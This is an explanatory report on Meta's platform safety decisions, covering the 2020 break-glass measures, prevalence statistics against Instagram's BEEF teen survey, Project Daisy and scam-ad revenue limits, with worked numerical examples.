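In September 2024 *Science*, which had published the feed study, printed a criticism of it by Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had used its break-glass measures during the experiment, so the people with a "normal" feed had an unusually strict one for part of the time. The feed study did not report this.

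In a separate Meta dataset on views of news articles, the critics found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found this share to be 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. (The 70% rise under the chronological feed is the same result, calculated relative to the ranked feed.) The critics concluded that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the difference.

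As a rough calculation, suppose the ordinary ranked feed gives people 100 views of untrustworthy articles, and the emergency measures cut that to 76. If 76 is 40.9% below the chronological feed, the chronological feed gives about 129. The measures might then explain nearly half of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, but the ordinary ranked feed would still give people 22% fewer of these views.

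Even this calculation depends on doubtful assumptions. The two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently, and the strictest measures covered only part of the experiment, so the calculation may overstate their effect. But false stories surged after the vote, which could have hidden some of the measures' effect. The 24% drop lasted until March 2021, even though the boost for high-quality news was off for a month in the middle, so the boost alone cannot explain the drop.

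The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time and warned that a different ranking might give different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they stood by their conclusions but agreed that readers should not apply them to other periods. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

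Their reply defends the experiment convincingly, since random assignment still gives a fair comparison between the two feeds people actually had. But many readers wanted to know what Facebook's usual ranking does, which the study can't show well. González-Bailón and colleagues later published a timeline of the changes, which *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* draws on, but the timeline would have been much more useful in the 2023 paper.

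The criticism's implications for the polarization finding are less clear. The measures probably made the two feeds differ more in how much untrustworthy news they contained, and the researchers still found no change in attitudes. But the measures may also have removed some of the inflammatory posts that a ranked feed would normally promote, and the experiment was supposed to test the effects of those posts.

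### If a restriction is safe in a crisis, why remove it?

Facebook responded that break-glass measures are blunt and affect many harmless posts. One measure slowed deep reshares. A company data scientist had proposed this in 2019, estimating that it would cut political misinformation by 25% in links and by half in photos. Stone said Facebook used the measure sparingly because it reduces "completely benign speech" just as much as inflammatory posts.

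A crisis can justify a blunt measure if harmful posts become more common, because a larger share of flagged posts will then be harmful. But the rise in 2020 was probably too small for this to matter much. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million incite violence, and a classifier flags half of them along with 1% of the rest. It flags 500 inciting posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so 4.8% of flagged posts incite violence. If the number of inciting posts rises by 45%, that share rises only to 6.8%.

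Each inciting post plausibly does more damage at a tense time. This supports temporary restrictions, but also suggests that the 2020 restrictions should have lasted at least until Congress confirmed the result, which was scheduled for a date known in advance.

The cap on group invitations shows why a company might drop a useful measure. Facebook ended the cap on December 16, restored it after the attack and later removed it again. In February 2021 its Growth team "urgently" asked for the removal of all the emergency measures on groups. An internal assessment found that lower limits cut accepted invitations by 16–29% and daily active groups by 1–2%, with no detectable effect on the outcomes staff cared about most. But it also noted that limits had slowed 400 people who were inviting others to the first Stop the Steal group on November 4.

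These results are compatible because a cap slows ordinary groups every day, but its main benefit comes from slowing a few dangerous groups, which barely affect an average across all groups. Facebook decided to use the cap only in emergencies. But the first Stop the Steal group gained over 360,000 members in less than a day, so a limit that managers switch on after recognizing an emergency may come too late.

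Facebook held back for political reasons as well as to protect growth. Former committee investigators wrote in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that they had expected to find companies protecting their profits, but found little direct evidence of this around the 2020 election. Most resistance to stronger action came from executives' fear of angering the right. This explanation fits Facebook's reluctance to act against Stop the Steal better than its decision to drop the invitation cap, which the committee's staff say it made because the cap hurt the growth of groups.

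The investigators argued that such tradeoffs are too important to leave to companies, and that Congress should lead a public discussion of them. But politicians have a stake in how platforms treat election claims. In 2020 the sitting president was the main source of false election claims, and his administration would have held any government power to switch these measures on and off.

The case for requiring disclosure is stronger. Dean Jackson, who worked on the committee's investigation, argued in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* (2024) that Meta should not be able to choose when it reveals these measures and to whom. If Facebook had been required to publish when each measure started and ended, and why, outsiders could have challenged the rollback in December, while there was still time to reverse it.

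Facebook could also have asked for evidence before removing a restriction, as it did before adding one. It reduced several measures in steps between December 1 and 10, but ten days is very little time to see whether a movement will grow back. A longer test could have left the measures on for some regions and off for others. Staff could also keep a milder version of a measure, as they did in December when they made one hate speech demotion permanent after raising the confidence it required from 50% to 70%. This kept some of the protection and affected fewer harmless posts.

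## Instagram's harm statistics and the user survey that contradicted them

When Facebook switched off its emergency measures in December 2020, it relied partly on its own measure of violent content to decide that the danger had passed. Meta regularly publishes statistics about harmful content, and most of them look reassuring. In 2021 a senior executive put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at 0.05%, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a page by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. That summer Instagram asked a large sample of its users about the past week, and just over half reported at least one problem from a list that ranged from unwanted sexual advances to too many ads. Both figures may be accurate, because the first is the share of views that went to content reviewers judged to be hate speech under Meta's rules, while the survey measured the share of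 people who had a problem by their own judgment.

### How Meta measures rule-breaking

Prevalence is a simple fraction:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{estimated views of rule-breaking content}}{\text{total views of content}}$$

The company can't check every view, so it estimates how many views were of posts that broke its rules. Staff draw a random sample of views, and reviewers check the post behind each one against the written rules. Because they sample views rather than posts, a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view. If reviewers label 100,000 views and find 50 violations, the estimate is 0.05% of views, with a margin of error of about 0.014 percentage points.

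Meta's other favorite statistic is the proactive rate:

$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{\text{removed posts that technology found before users reported them}}{\text{all removed posts}}$$

The proactive rate can be high while most harmful posts stay up. One internal researcher estimated that Facebook caught less than 1% of hate speech in Afghanistan, according to CBS News. The rate can even rise as enforcement gets worse. Suppose software removes 90 posts and user reports lead to the removal of another 10, which makes the proactive rate 90%. If Facebook then made its reporting form so awkward that user reports led to only one removal, the proactive rate would rise to about 99%, even though total removals would fall from 100 to 91.

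Prevalence does not have this flaw, since a random sample includes posts that the software missed. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for New Mexico in its lawsuit against Meta, testified that Meta's published reports assess the company's "own ability to detect problems" rather than how common the problems are (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). This is a good criticism of the proactive rate but seems wrong about prevalence, which has other weaknesses.

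### From views to people

A prevalence of 0.05% means that one view in 2,000 is of a violation. If someone sees 1,000 posts a week and each view is an independent draw, the chance of meeting at least one violation that week is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.39$$

A figure that sounds negligible could mean that 39% of users see a violation in a given week and 86% see at least one over four weeks.

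But views are not independent, because a personalized feed shows people more of what they have already looked at. In the made-up cases below, prevalence is always 0.05% and everyone sees 1,000 posts a week.

| Who sees the violations | Violations per person per week | Users who see at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally likely to | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2% of users get half of them | 12.5 for the 2%, 0.26 for the rest | 24% |
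| 5% of users get all of them | 10 for the 5%, none for the rest | 5% |

In the last case, 95% of users never see a violation, while the rest see about 520 a year. If the posts promote self-harm, this could be much worse than the first case, even though prevalence is the same in both.

Exposure is somewhat concentrated in practice. Revealing Reality (2025) surveyed children about several platforms and found that, of those who had seen people talk about their experiences of self-harm, 12% had seen this ten or more times in a week on at least one platform. Many of these posts probably break no rule, so this is evidence about how exposure clusters, not about violations.

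Prevalence can also fall without any improvement for users. If everyone starts watching an extra 1,000 harmless videos a week, prevalence halves to 0.025%, but each person still has a 39% chance of seeing a violation. Loosening a rule also lowers prevalence, because posts that only the old rule banned are no longer counted.

### Arturo Bejar's second job at the company

From 2009 to 2015, Arturo Bejar ran the engineering group responsible for protecting and supporting Facebook's users. He told senators in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that by 2015 his team knew that well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically break a rule. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, staff looking at the content could see nothing wrong with it. For example, an ordinary photo of a party can hurt someone whose friends did not invite them.

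The team therefore asked teenagers what had happened and how they felt, using wording it had tested with them. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds who started these questions finished them. After several rounds of changes, 82% did, although the later version also covered more kinds of problems.

Bejar returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, because his daughter and her friends had been getting sexual advances and harassment on the app since they were 14. He found that the company had dropped almost all the earlier tools and that nobody on the new team had heard of the work. In November 2020 he and his colleagues proposed that Instagram set formal goals for reducing "bad experiences", as users defined them. Managers did not accept the whole plan, but they gave the team more resources, and it developed a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF).

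### What the survey asked

Instagram put the survey to almost 240,000 users between June 27 and July 8, 2021. The method is in internal slides from Instagram (2024), which became public through a court filing. The survey covered 22 problems, and each person answered questions about five of them, chosen at random. Three of the questions were:

- "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?"
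- "Have you ever seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to do so, on Instagram?"
- Has anyone on Instagram ever insulted or disrespected you, contacted you inappropriately, damaged your reputation, threatened you or left you out?

People could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago", or "no", and the main results count only the first answer. The middle option makes the weekly figure more reliable. People who had a bad experience a month ago want to mention it, and if the only choices are yes and no, some will say it happened in the last week. Staff explained this in notes on an older survey, TRIPS. Bejar released the notes with his own emails as *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*.

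Of the respondents, 51.6% reported at least one problem in the past week. This is a poor measure of harm, because the list also included app crashes, too many ads and too few people seeing one's posts. But each person was asked about only five of the 22 problems, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 must have been higher.

The survey was also an experiment. Instagram gave it to ordinary users and to a holdout group that had not received the well-being staff's recent changes. Ordinary users were significantly less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The slides list no other significant differences, although Instagram had chosen the sample size to detect a gap of one percentage point. This suggests that half a year of work had done little about most of the problems the staff were trying to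 reduce. The experiment also shows that Instagram could have used people's reported experiences to judge a product change, just as it used clicks.

### The figures for young teenagers

On October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Bejar emailed Zuckerberg, Sandberg, Mosseri and Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. He included the survey's results for users aged 13 to 15, but some of the numbers researchers had given him were too high because they were percentages of the teenagers who had reported at least one problem, not of all teenagers who took the survey. Since 54.1% of this age group had reported a problem, multiplying by 0.541 corrects the error, so that 24.4%, for example, becomes 13.2%.

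The table gives the corrected results alongside the results for all users, which come from CCDH. The corrected figures come from The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, except the one for being bullied, which is the figure in Bejar's email multiplied in the same way.

| In the past seven days | Ages 13–15, first figure | Ages 13–15, corrected | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% | 11.9% |
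| Was a target of bullying | 21.8% | about 12% | |
| Felt worse because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21% | 19.2% |
| Witnessed bullying | | 27% | |
| Saw someone self-harm or threaten to | | 8.4% | 6.7% |

The corrected bullying figure fits the slides, in which 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls in this age group said they had been targets. Girls were much more likely than boys to feel worse about themselves (27.4% against 14.6%).

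Young teenagers were only slightly more likely than users in general to report unwanted advances, so the 13% figure is alarming mainly because the recipients were children. Among all users who reported an advance, 93.8% said it came from someone they didn't know, and 68.6% said it happened in private messages.

Bejar's email also claimed that only 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and that only 2% of those got the content taken down. Out of 10,000 users, about 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it and one would get the content taken down. This is weaker evidence against Instagram's moderation than it seems, because the bad experiences included technical problems, such as a frozen app, that people wouldn't report to moderators. But in September 2023, as far as Bejar could tell, a minor still had no way to flag a conversation as an unwanted sexual advance.

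Sandberg expressed sympathy for Bejar's daughter but offered no plan, and Mosseri asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg did not reply, though according to Bejar he had always done so before.

### Do the two measures really conflict?

In his email, Bejar gave an example of harm that prevalence leaves out. His daughter, then 16, posted about cars, and someone commented, "Get back to the kitchen." The comment upset her, but it was far from breaking any rule, so a reviewer who found it in a sample of views would have counted it as harmless. She could delete the comment or block the commenter, who could then post similar comments to someone else.

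He asked the company to find out what share of the content behind people's bad experiences broke its rules, and suggested it might be under 10 percent. This was the right question. Instagram could have answered it by asking people to point to the post that had upset them and having reviewers label it. Without that figure, nobody could tell whether better enforcement would solve most of the problem or almost none of it.

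Part of the gap arises because prevalence counts views, while the survey counts users. Users who had seen self-harm reported seeing it three to four times that week, on average. If 6.7% of users see 3.5 such posts each, the average across all users is 0.23 posts. If users see 1,000 posts a week, that is about 0.02% of views. Meta could correctly publish a prevalence that low while one user in 15 saw someone self-harm or threaten to every week. The average may be somewhat too low because the analysts counted "10 or more" as 10, but correcting that would probably not change the result much.

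The gap for unwanted advances has a different cause. Most arrived in private messages, so a measure based on views of posts would not count them, however strict the rules were.

Meta denied that it had neglected the surveys. Its spokesman Andy Stone said it was "absurd" to suggest a conflict between the surveys and prevalence, and that "we take actions based on both", according to the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). The internal documents partly support this. They show that Meta ran TRIPS before BEEF, tracked the results over time on dashboards, and had written guidance for teams that wanted to set goals based on those results.

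The company published prevalence, but Mosseri said in a 2025 deposition that it did not share survey results "in general". The New Mexico judge later found that the prevalence reports did not adequately inform the public about the risks to young users.

Bejar and a colleague told the Journal that BEEF "hit a wall" among managers who had built their careers on improving prevalence. Bejar also testified that metrics determine how many people work in a department. If so, a problem that appears only in a survey will have few people working on it, even if everyone who reads the survey believes the results.

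### How far to trust what users report

Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in the same deposition, according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). This survey does call for caution. Stone told the Journal that it covered users worldwide and did not define "unwanted advances", so the answers could include anything from a clumsy compliment to a demand for nude photos. Instagram also knew the ages of only 67.5% of respondents, because many quit before the end. Those who reported a problem had to answer follow-up questions before giving their age, so more of them may have dropped out, which would make the rates by age too low.

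False answers matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose only 1% of young teenagers received an advance in a given week, and 5% of the others said yes by mistake or as a joke. The survey would show about 6%, most of it error. But for the survey to show 13% when the true rate is 1%, about 12% of the teenagers with nothing to report would have to say yes. That seems unlikely, so the vague wording is a more serious problem than false answers.

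According to Shepparton News, Stone also said Instagram's figure for unwanted nudity, 19% of users aged 13 to 15, came from a survey, not a review of posts. This is true, but a review of posts could not have shown whether users wanted to see them.

Outside surveys suggest that such answers are more than noise. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* analyzes a survey of US adults that researchers repeated several times from March 2023. People who reported a negative experience in one round were more likely to report one in another (a correlation of about 0.35), and the events they described matched the news at the time. Over a year, the share who reported a negative experience on any platform fell from one in three to just over one in four, but the share for Instagram did not change significantly.

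A more recent survey of young people by the Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a British suicide prevention charity, covered Instagram and five other platforms and found that 11% had seen content showing self-harm. Its questions and platforms differ too much from BEEF's to show a trend, but the result makes it harder to dismiss Instagram's 8.4% as a fluke.

### When is a small group big enough?

In a 2017 employee discussion of research on excessive use, Mosseri wrote that "1.3 percent of people in the US spending 30-plus hours a week" sounded like a lot. The researcher replied that whether the group was big enough to justify a response was a judgment call. *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026) presents this as an exchange about Instagram. But Mosseri then ran Facebook's News Feed and didn't take over Instagram until 2018, so the figure may refer to Facebook.

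Lubin argues that the worst harms fall on small groups like this one, and that studies of typical users miss them. A rough calculation shows why a launch review would miss them too. Suppose the average user spends four hours a week on the app, and a new feature helps the heaviest 1.3% cut their time from 30 hours to 15. Average time falls by 0.2 hours, or about 5%, which most product teams would consider a disaster. If the same people's well-being improves by half a standard deviation, the average across all users rises by only 0.0065 standard deviations, which no ordinary test would detect.

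In the fall of 2018, Facebook staff proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, Duffy reports in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*. A planning document listed lost engagement as a possible tradeoff. Facebook never carried out the audit, though Meta says other research on the subject led to design changes.

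One such study, which Facebook published in May 2019, surveyed 20,000 users and estimated that about 3% of US users had "problematic use", meaning they felt unable to control their use and it caused trouble with sleep, work or relationships. The rate was highest among teenagers and young adults. The researchers recommended making it easier to take breaks and considering fewer notifications.

Instagram introduced "take a break" reminders for teenagers in 2021, but users had to turn them on. According to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, Bejar testified in 2026 that the feature was "designed to fail" because most people never change such a setting. That Meta intended it to fail is his interpretation, but Meta's own figures support his point that most people keep the default. After Meta made stricter limits the default for teenagers, it said that 97% of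 those aged 13 to 15 kept them on.

### Project Daisy

Project Daisy tested hiding a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. Facebook and Instagram announced the test in November 2019, hoping to reduce the stress teenagers felt about likes and to show that the company "cares about wellbeing". *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reconstructs what happened from the Facebook Papers.

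On Instagram, the change reduced engagement, lowered revenue by 1.0%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, and lowered ad clicks by about 0.9%. Users said that likes mattered less to them and that the change was good for them and for others, but they found it harder to tell which posts were popular. One participant said he would read a meme only if it had a lot of likes.

The research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020. It admitted that the results did not make a strong case and called the decision "a judgment call". It cited "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics" as a reason to launch. A later document also discussed blocking the launch because Daisy had missed its commercial targets. Instagram released it in May 2021, 14 months late, as an option that users had to turn on.

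The team recommended dropping Daisy on Facebook because hiding likes did little for older users, who had not worried much about them. Teenagers there reported similar benefits to those on Instagram, but they made up only about 5% of users. If Daisy helped teenagers and did nothing for anyone else, the average benefit per Facebook user would be about a twentieth of the benefit to a teenager.

Meta had a reasonable case against hiding likes for everyone, since the benefits were modest and Instagram said some people found the change annoying. But this doesn't explain why Meta left the feature off for teenagers. Hiding like counts by default only for teenagers, with a switch to turn them back on, would have helped the group that benefited most and cost much less revenue than hiding them for everyone. In 2026 the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to make hidden like counts the default for users under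 18 in that state.

Daisy at least reached users in some form. In 2019 staff also proposed disabling beauty filters. Instagram's head of policy, the head of the Facebook app and Mosseri all supported the plan, but Zuckerberg rejected it. In August 2021, while analysts were still cleaning the BEEF data, he also turned down a request for more investment in work on addiction, self-harm and bullying, on the grounds that staffing was "too constrained".

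## Scam advertisements and the revenue limit on enforcement at Meta

Most harmful posts earn a platform money only indirectly, by keeping people on the app, but scammers who buy ads pay Meta directly, so Meta loses revenue when it bans them. In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of investigations by Jeff Horwitz, one of them co-written with Engen Tham, into how Meta handled this conflict. The first, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, draws on documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff wrote between 2021 and 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the series.

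Reuters quoted from the documents and published a few excerpts. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view", and outsiders can't rule that out. But most of the figures are Meta's own estimates, and Stone mainly disputed what they meant.

### What the estimates included

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. This category included illegal casinos, sexual services and dubious health products. A narrower category, "higher risk" ads with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of these ads a day, or about five per person if it has 3 billion users. It counted another 22 billion daily scam attempts that involved no paid ad, such as fake dating profiles.

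Stone called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta had later arrived at a lower one, which he declined to give. In February 2026, Rima Amin, a Meta policy manager, said at an advertising conference that the estimate also included suspicious ads that Meta could not confirm as fraud, and ads from honest businesses that scammers seemed to have copied. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports that "real scams" might have been 3–4% of 2024 revenue.

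Meta's revenue that year was $164.5 billion, so Amin's range comes to between $4.9 billion and $6.6 billion. That range is a good reason not to call the whole $16 billion scam revenue. But it is close to the $7 billion estimated for higher-risk ads, so Meta's correction barely changes that estimate.

### The 95% threshold

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company bans an advertiser only if that estimate is at least 95%. The made-up numbers below show the effects of different thresholds. In this example, 100,000 advertisers each spend $1,000 a month, 8,000 of them are frauds, and nobody else buys the ad space when Meta bans someone.

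| Ban at a score of | Frauds banned | Frauds missed | Honest advertisers banned | Monthly revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 980 | 7,020 | 20 | $1 million (1%) |
| 80% or more | 2,730 | 5,270 | 270 | $3 million (3%) |
| 50% or more | 5,330 | 2,670 | 1,670 | $7 million (7%) |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% catches 1,750 more frauds and bans another 250 honest businesses. Lowering it further, to 50%, catches 2,600 more frauds but bans another 1,400 honest businesses.

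The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If $C$ is the harm from banning an honest advertiser and $H$ is the harm from leaving a fraud active, a ban does more good than harm when the probability of fraud $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C + H}$$

A 95% threshold is therefore right only if a mistaken ban is 19 times as harmful as a missed fraud. That ratio seems hard to defend for investment scams, since an honest business can prove its identity and get its account back, while a victim may never recover the money. A high threshold makes more sense if the scores are unreliable, or if Meta has a milder penalty for advertisers who score below it.

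Meta treated some advertisers much more leniently than this. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without being shut down. Other scams didn't break Meta's rules, so no threshold would have caught them. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the rules. The rest, they wrote, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter."

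### Charging suspected scammers more

In 2024 Meta introduced a milder penalty, called "penalty bids", for likely scammers below the threshold. Advertisers compete for ad space in an auction, and suspected scammers now have to pay more to win. Facebook's demotions of hate speech in 2020 similarly allowed it to act on weaker evidence than removal required.

Suppose Meta counts a suspected scammer's bid at half its value, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. A scammer bids $10 for a thousand views. The scammer loses to an honest rival who bids $6, because the $10 bid counts as only $5. The scammer still beats a rival who bids $4, but pays $8 instead of $4. Users see fewer scam ads, and Meta earns twice as much from the one it still shows.

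Stone said penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that in tests scam reports fell and overall ad revenue dropped slightly. If so, the bids were not simply a way to profit from fraud. But they may favor the scammers who take the most from each victim, since those scammers may be best able to afford the higher price.

Meta could also use penalty bids instead of a ban. In 2024 it found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. It responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company, but did not say when.

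### A limit on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would reduce Meta's total revenue by more than 0.15% in the first half of that year. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote. "We have specific revenue guardrails."

The revenue limit was a guardrail metric on safety work, as MSI had been in 2020, but it protected revenue that came partly from fraud. The manager noted that the limit counted revenue lost by blocking scam ads as well as revenue lost by blocking harmless ads by mistake.

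Better detection would therefore hardly help. In the example above, 0.15% of monthly revenue is $150,000, the spending of 150 advertisers. If Meta already bans everyone who scores 95% or more, the team could remove only 150 of the remaining 7,020 frauds, even if it never made a mistake. This limit mostly protects revenue. To protect honest businesses, Meta could instead cap the number of honest advertisers banned by mistake. With a cap of 150, the team could remove roughly 1,050 frauds from the group scoring between 80% and 95%.

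The limit may have been less strict than it looks, because another advertiser usually takes the space when Meta blocks an ad. If Meta subtracted that replacement revenue, the team could have blocked more than $135 million worth of scam ads, but Reuters does not report how Meta did the calculation. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and "was not a hard limit", but the manager's message suggests that the team treated it as one.

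After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, Meta executives set targets for reducing the share of revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. The share was to fall from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The executives called this approach moderate and gave priority to countries where they expected regulators to act soon.

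A strategy document from that November explains some of the reasoning. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, and the document said this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." Another document put possible penalties at up to $1 billion. The strategy document also recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

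### What happened in China

The best evidence that Meta could have removed more of these ads comes from China. China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets its companies advertise on them to people abroad, and those companies spent over $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money paid for ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year.

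Meta then asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck," according to one document. It later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. There was no control group, but the share fell when enforcement increased and rose after it stopped, which is better evidence that enforcement reduced the share than a single drop would be.

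In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had brought in $28 million in a month from rule-breaking Chinese ads. More than three quarters of the spending came through accounts with special protections for Meta's partner agencies. As with cross-check, Meta left flagged ads from these accounts up until a person reviewed them. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the $28 million, and still wanted to check that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said the numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

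### Why people who click see more scams

Meta's staff also noted that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. The ad system chooses ads partly by each person's apparent interests, and it counts a click as a sign of interest even when the ad is a scam.

Suppose the system ranks ads by the price bid per click times the predicted chance of a click. A fake investment ad with a $2 bid and a 1% chance of a click scores 2 cents. After someone clicks on a similar ad, the predicted chance for that person might rise to 3%, and the score to 6 cents. If Meta then halves the score as a penalty, the ad still scores 3 cents, more than it did before the click. The penalty works for most users, but it may not be enough to protect the people most likely to fall for the scam. Users see an average of five scam ads a day, but a smaller group probably sees many more.

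Meta's tools can also optimize a scam ad to make it more persuasive. Horwitz tested this by placing ads that promised a 10% return every week, which Meta's rules forbid. He bought them through agencies that had access to the accounts of Chinese partners, and told the agencies that he intended to break the rules. More than 20,000 people saw the ads. Meta's software offered to write new versions with AI, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and to spend his money on whichever version performed best. Horwitz declined.

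### Cleaning up what inspectors search

Meta's public Ad Library lets anyone search the ads on its platforms by keyword. In 2024 its staff realized that regulators in Japan were using the library as a simple test of how well the company dealt with scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser, which would cost it revenue.

Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. By the end, they had found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. Internal documents described the aim as improving the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists." A prominent legislator publicly praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification,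 though the cleanup may not have been the reason.

Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for use in the United States, Europe, India and elsewhere, and built keyword lists to "mimic what regulators may search for." It also changed the library to show only active ads by default, so that ads it had blocked no longer appeared in a normal search.

Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Each deletion does help, since the ad stops reaching people. But a regulator's search is useful only if the ads it finds are typical of the rest. Suppose a country has 100,000 scam ads, and 2,000 of them match the searches regulators use. If Meta deletes 1,900 of those, regulators see a 95% drop, while the total has fallen by 1.9%.

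This is an example of Goodhart's law. The number of scam ads in a keyword search was a reasonable proxy until Meta started working on those results. Regulators could make the test much harder to game by checking a random sample of the ads people saw, or by changing their search terms without telling Meta.

Meta's evidence of progress has a similar weakness. In November 2025 Stone said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Scams may have become less common, but people can also give up on reporting them. In 2023 staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports of scam messages it received each week. Meta (2026) reported removing 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. The 92% is a proactive rate, so it leaves out the scam ads Meta missed.

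### Verification and the cost of refusing it

Meta's staff thought that verifying all advertisers would reduce scams and that the company could introduce it in any country in under six weeks. They estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion and that blocking unverified advertisers could lose Meta up to 4.8% of its total revenue. Meta adopted a stance they called "reactive only", accepting universal verification only where the law required it. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulators.

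Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff concluded that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit there, and the company rushed to comply. In Meta's tests in places with verification rules, verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reported that investment scam ads fell by 96%, but over a longer period in which it also introduced its own AI scanning and a reporting portal.

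Meta's ad system showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries instead, which recovered much of the lost revenue. "This would go for harm as well," one document noted. A national rule can therefore protect one country's users partly by shifting harm to users elsewhere, and a worldwide rule would do more good than the Taiwanese results alone suggest.

Meta has since expanded advertiser verification but has not made it universal. Verified advertisers supplied 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% by late 2025, and Meta aims for 90% by the end of 2026. It says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* reports that verified advertisers account for more than 98% of the Google ads people see. That figure measures ads seen rather than revenue, but it suggests that near-universal verification is practical.

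### Regulators and courts in 2026

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority repeatedly found that a few repeat offenders were responsible for most of the illegal financial ads it identified on Meta's platforms. A person familiar with the regulator's work said it had seen no material change in Meta's approach, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. Meta denied ignoring the regulator's reports.

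In the United States, the Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam ads in April (KTVU, *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*, 2026). Santa Clara County sued in May on behalf of all Californians, citing the leaked documents (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta's defenses include Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Meta has won some early rulings in related cases. A federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent real estate ads in June, and another dismissed two proposed class actions over stock scams, holding that federal securities law barred the state claims (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*).

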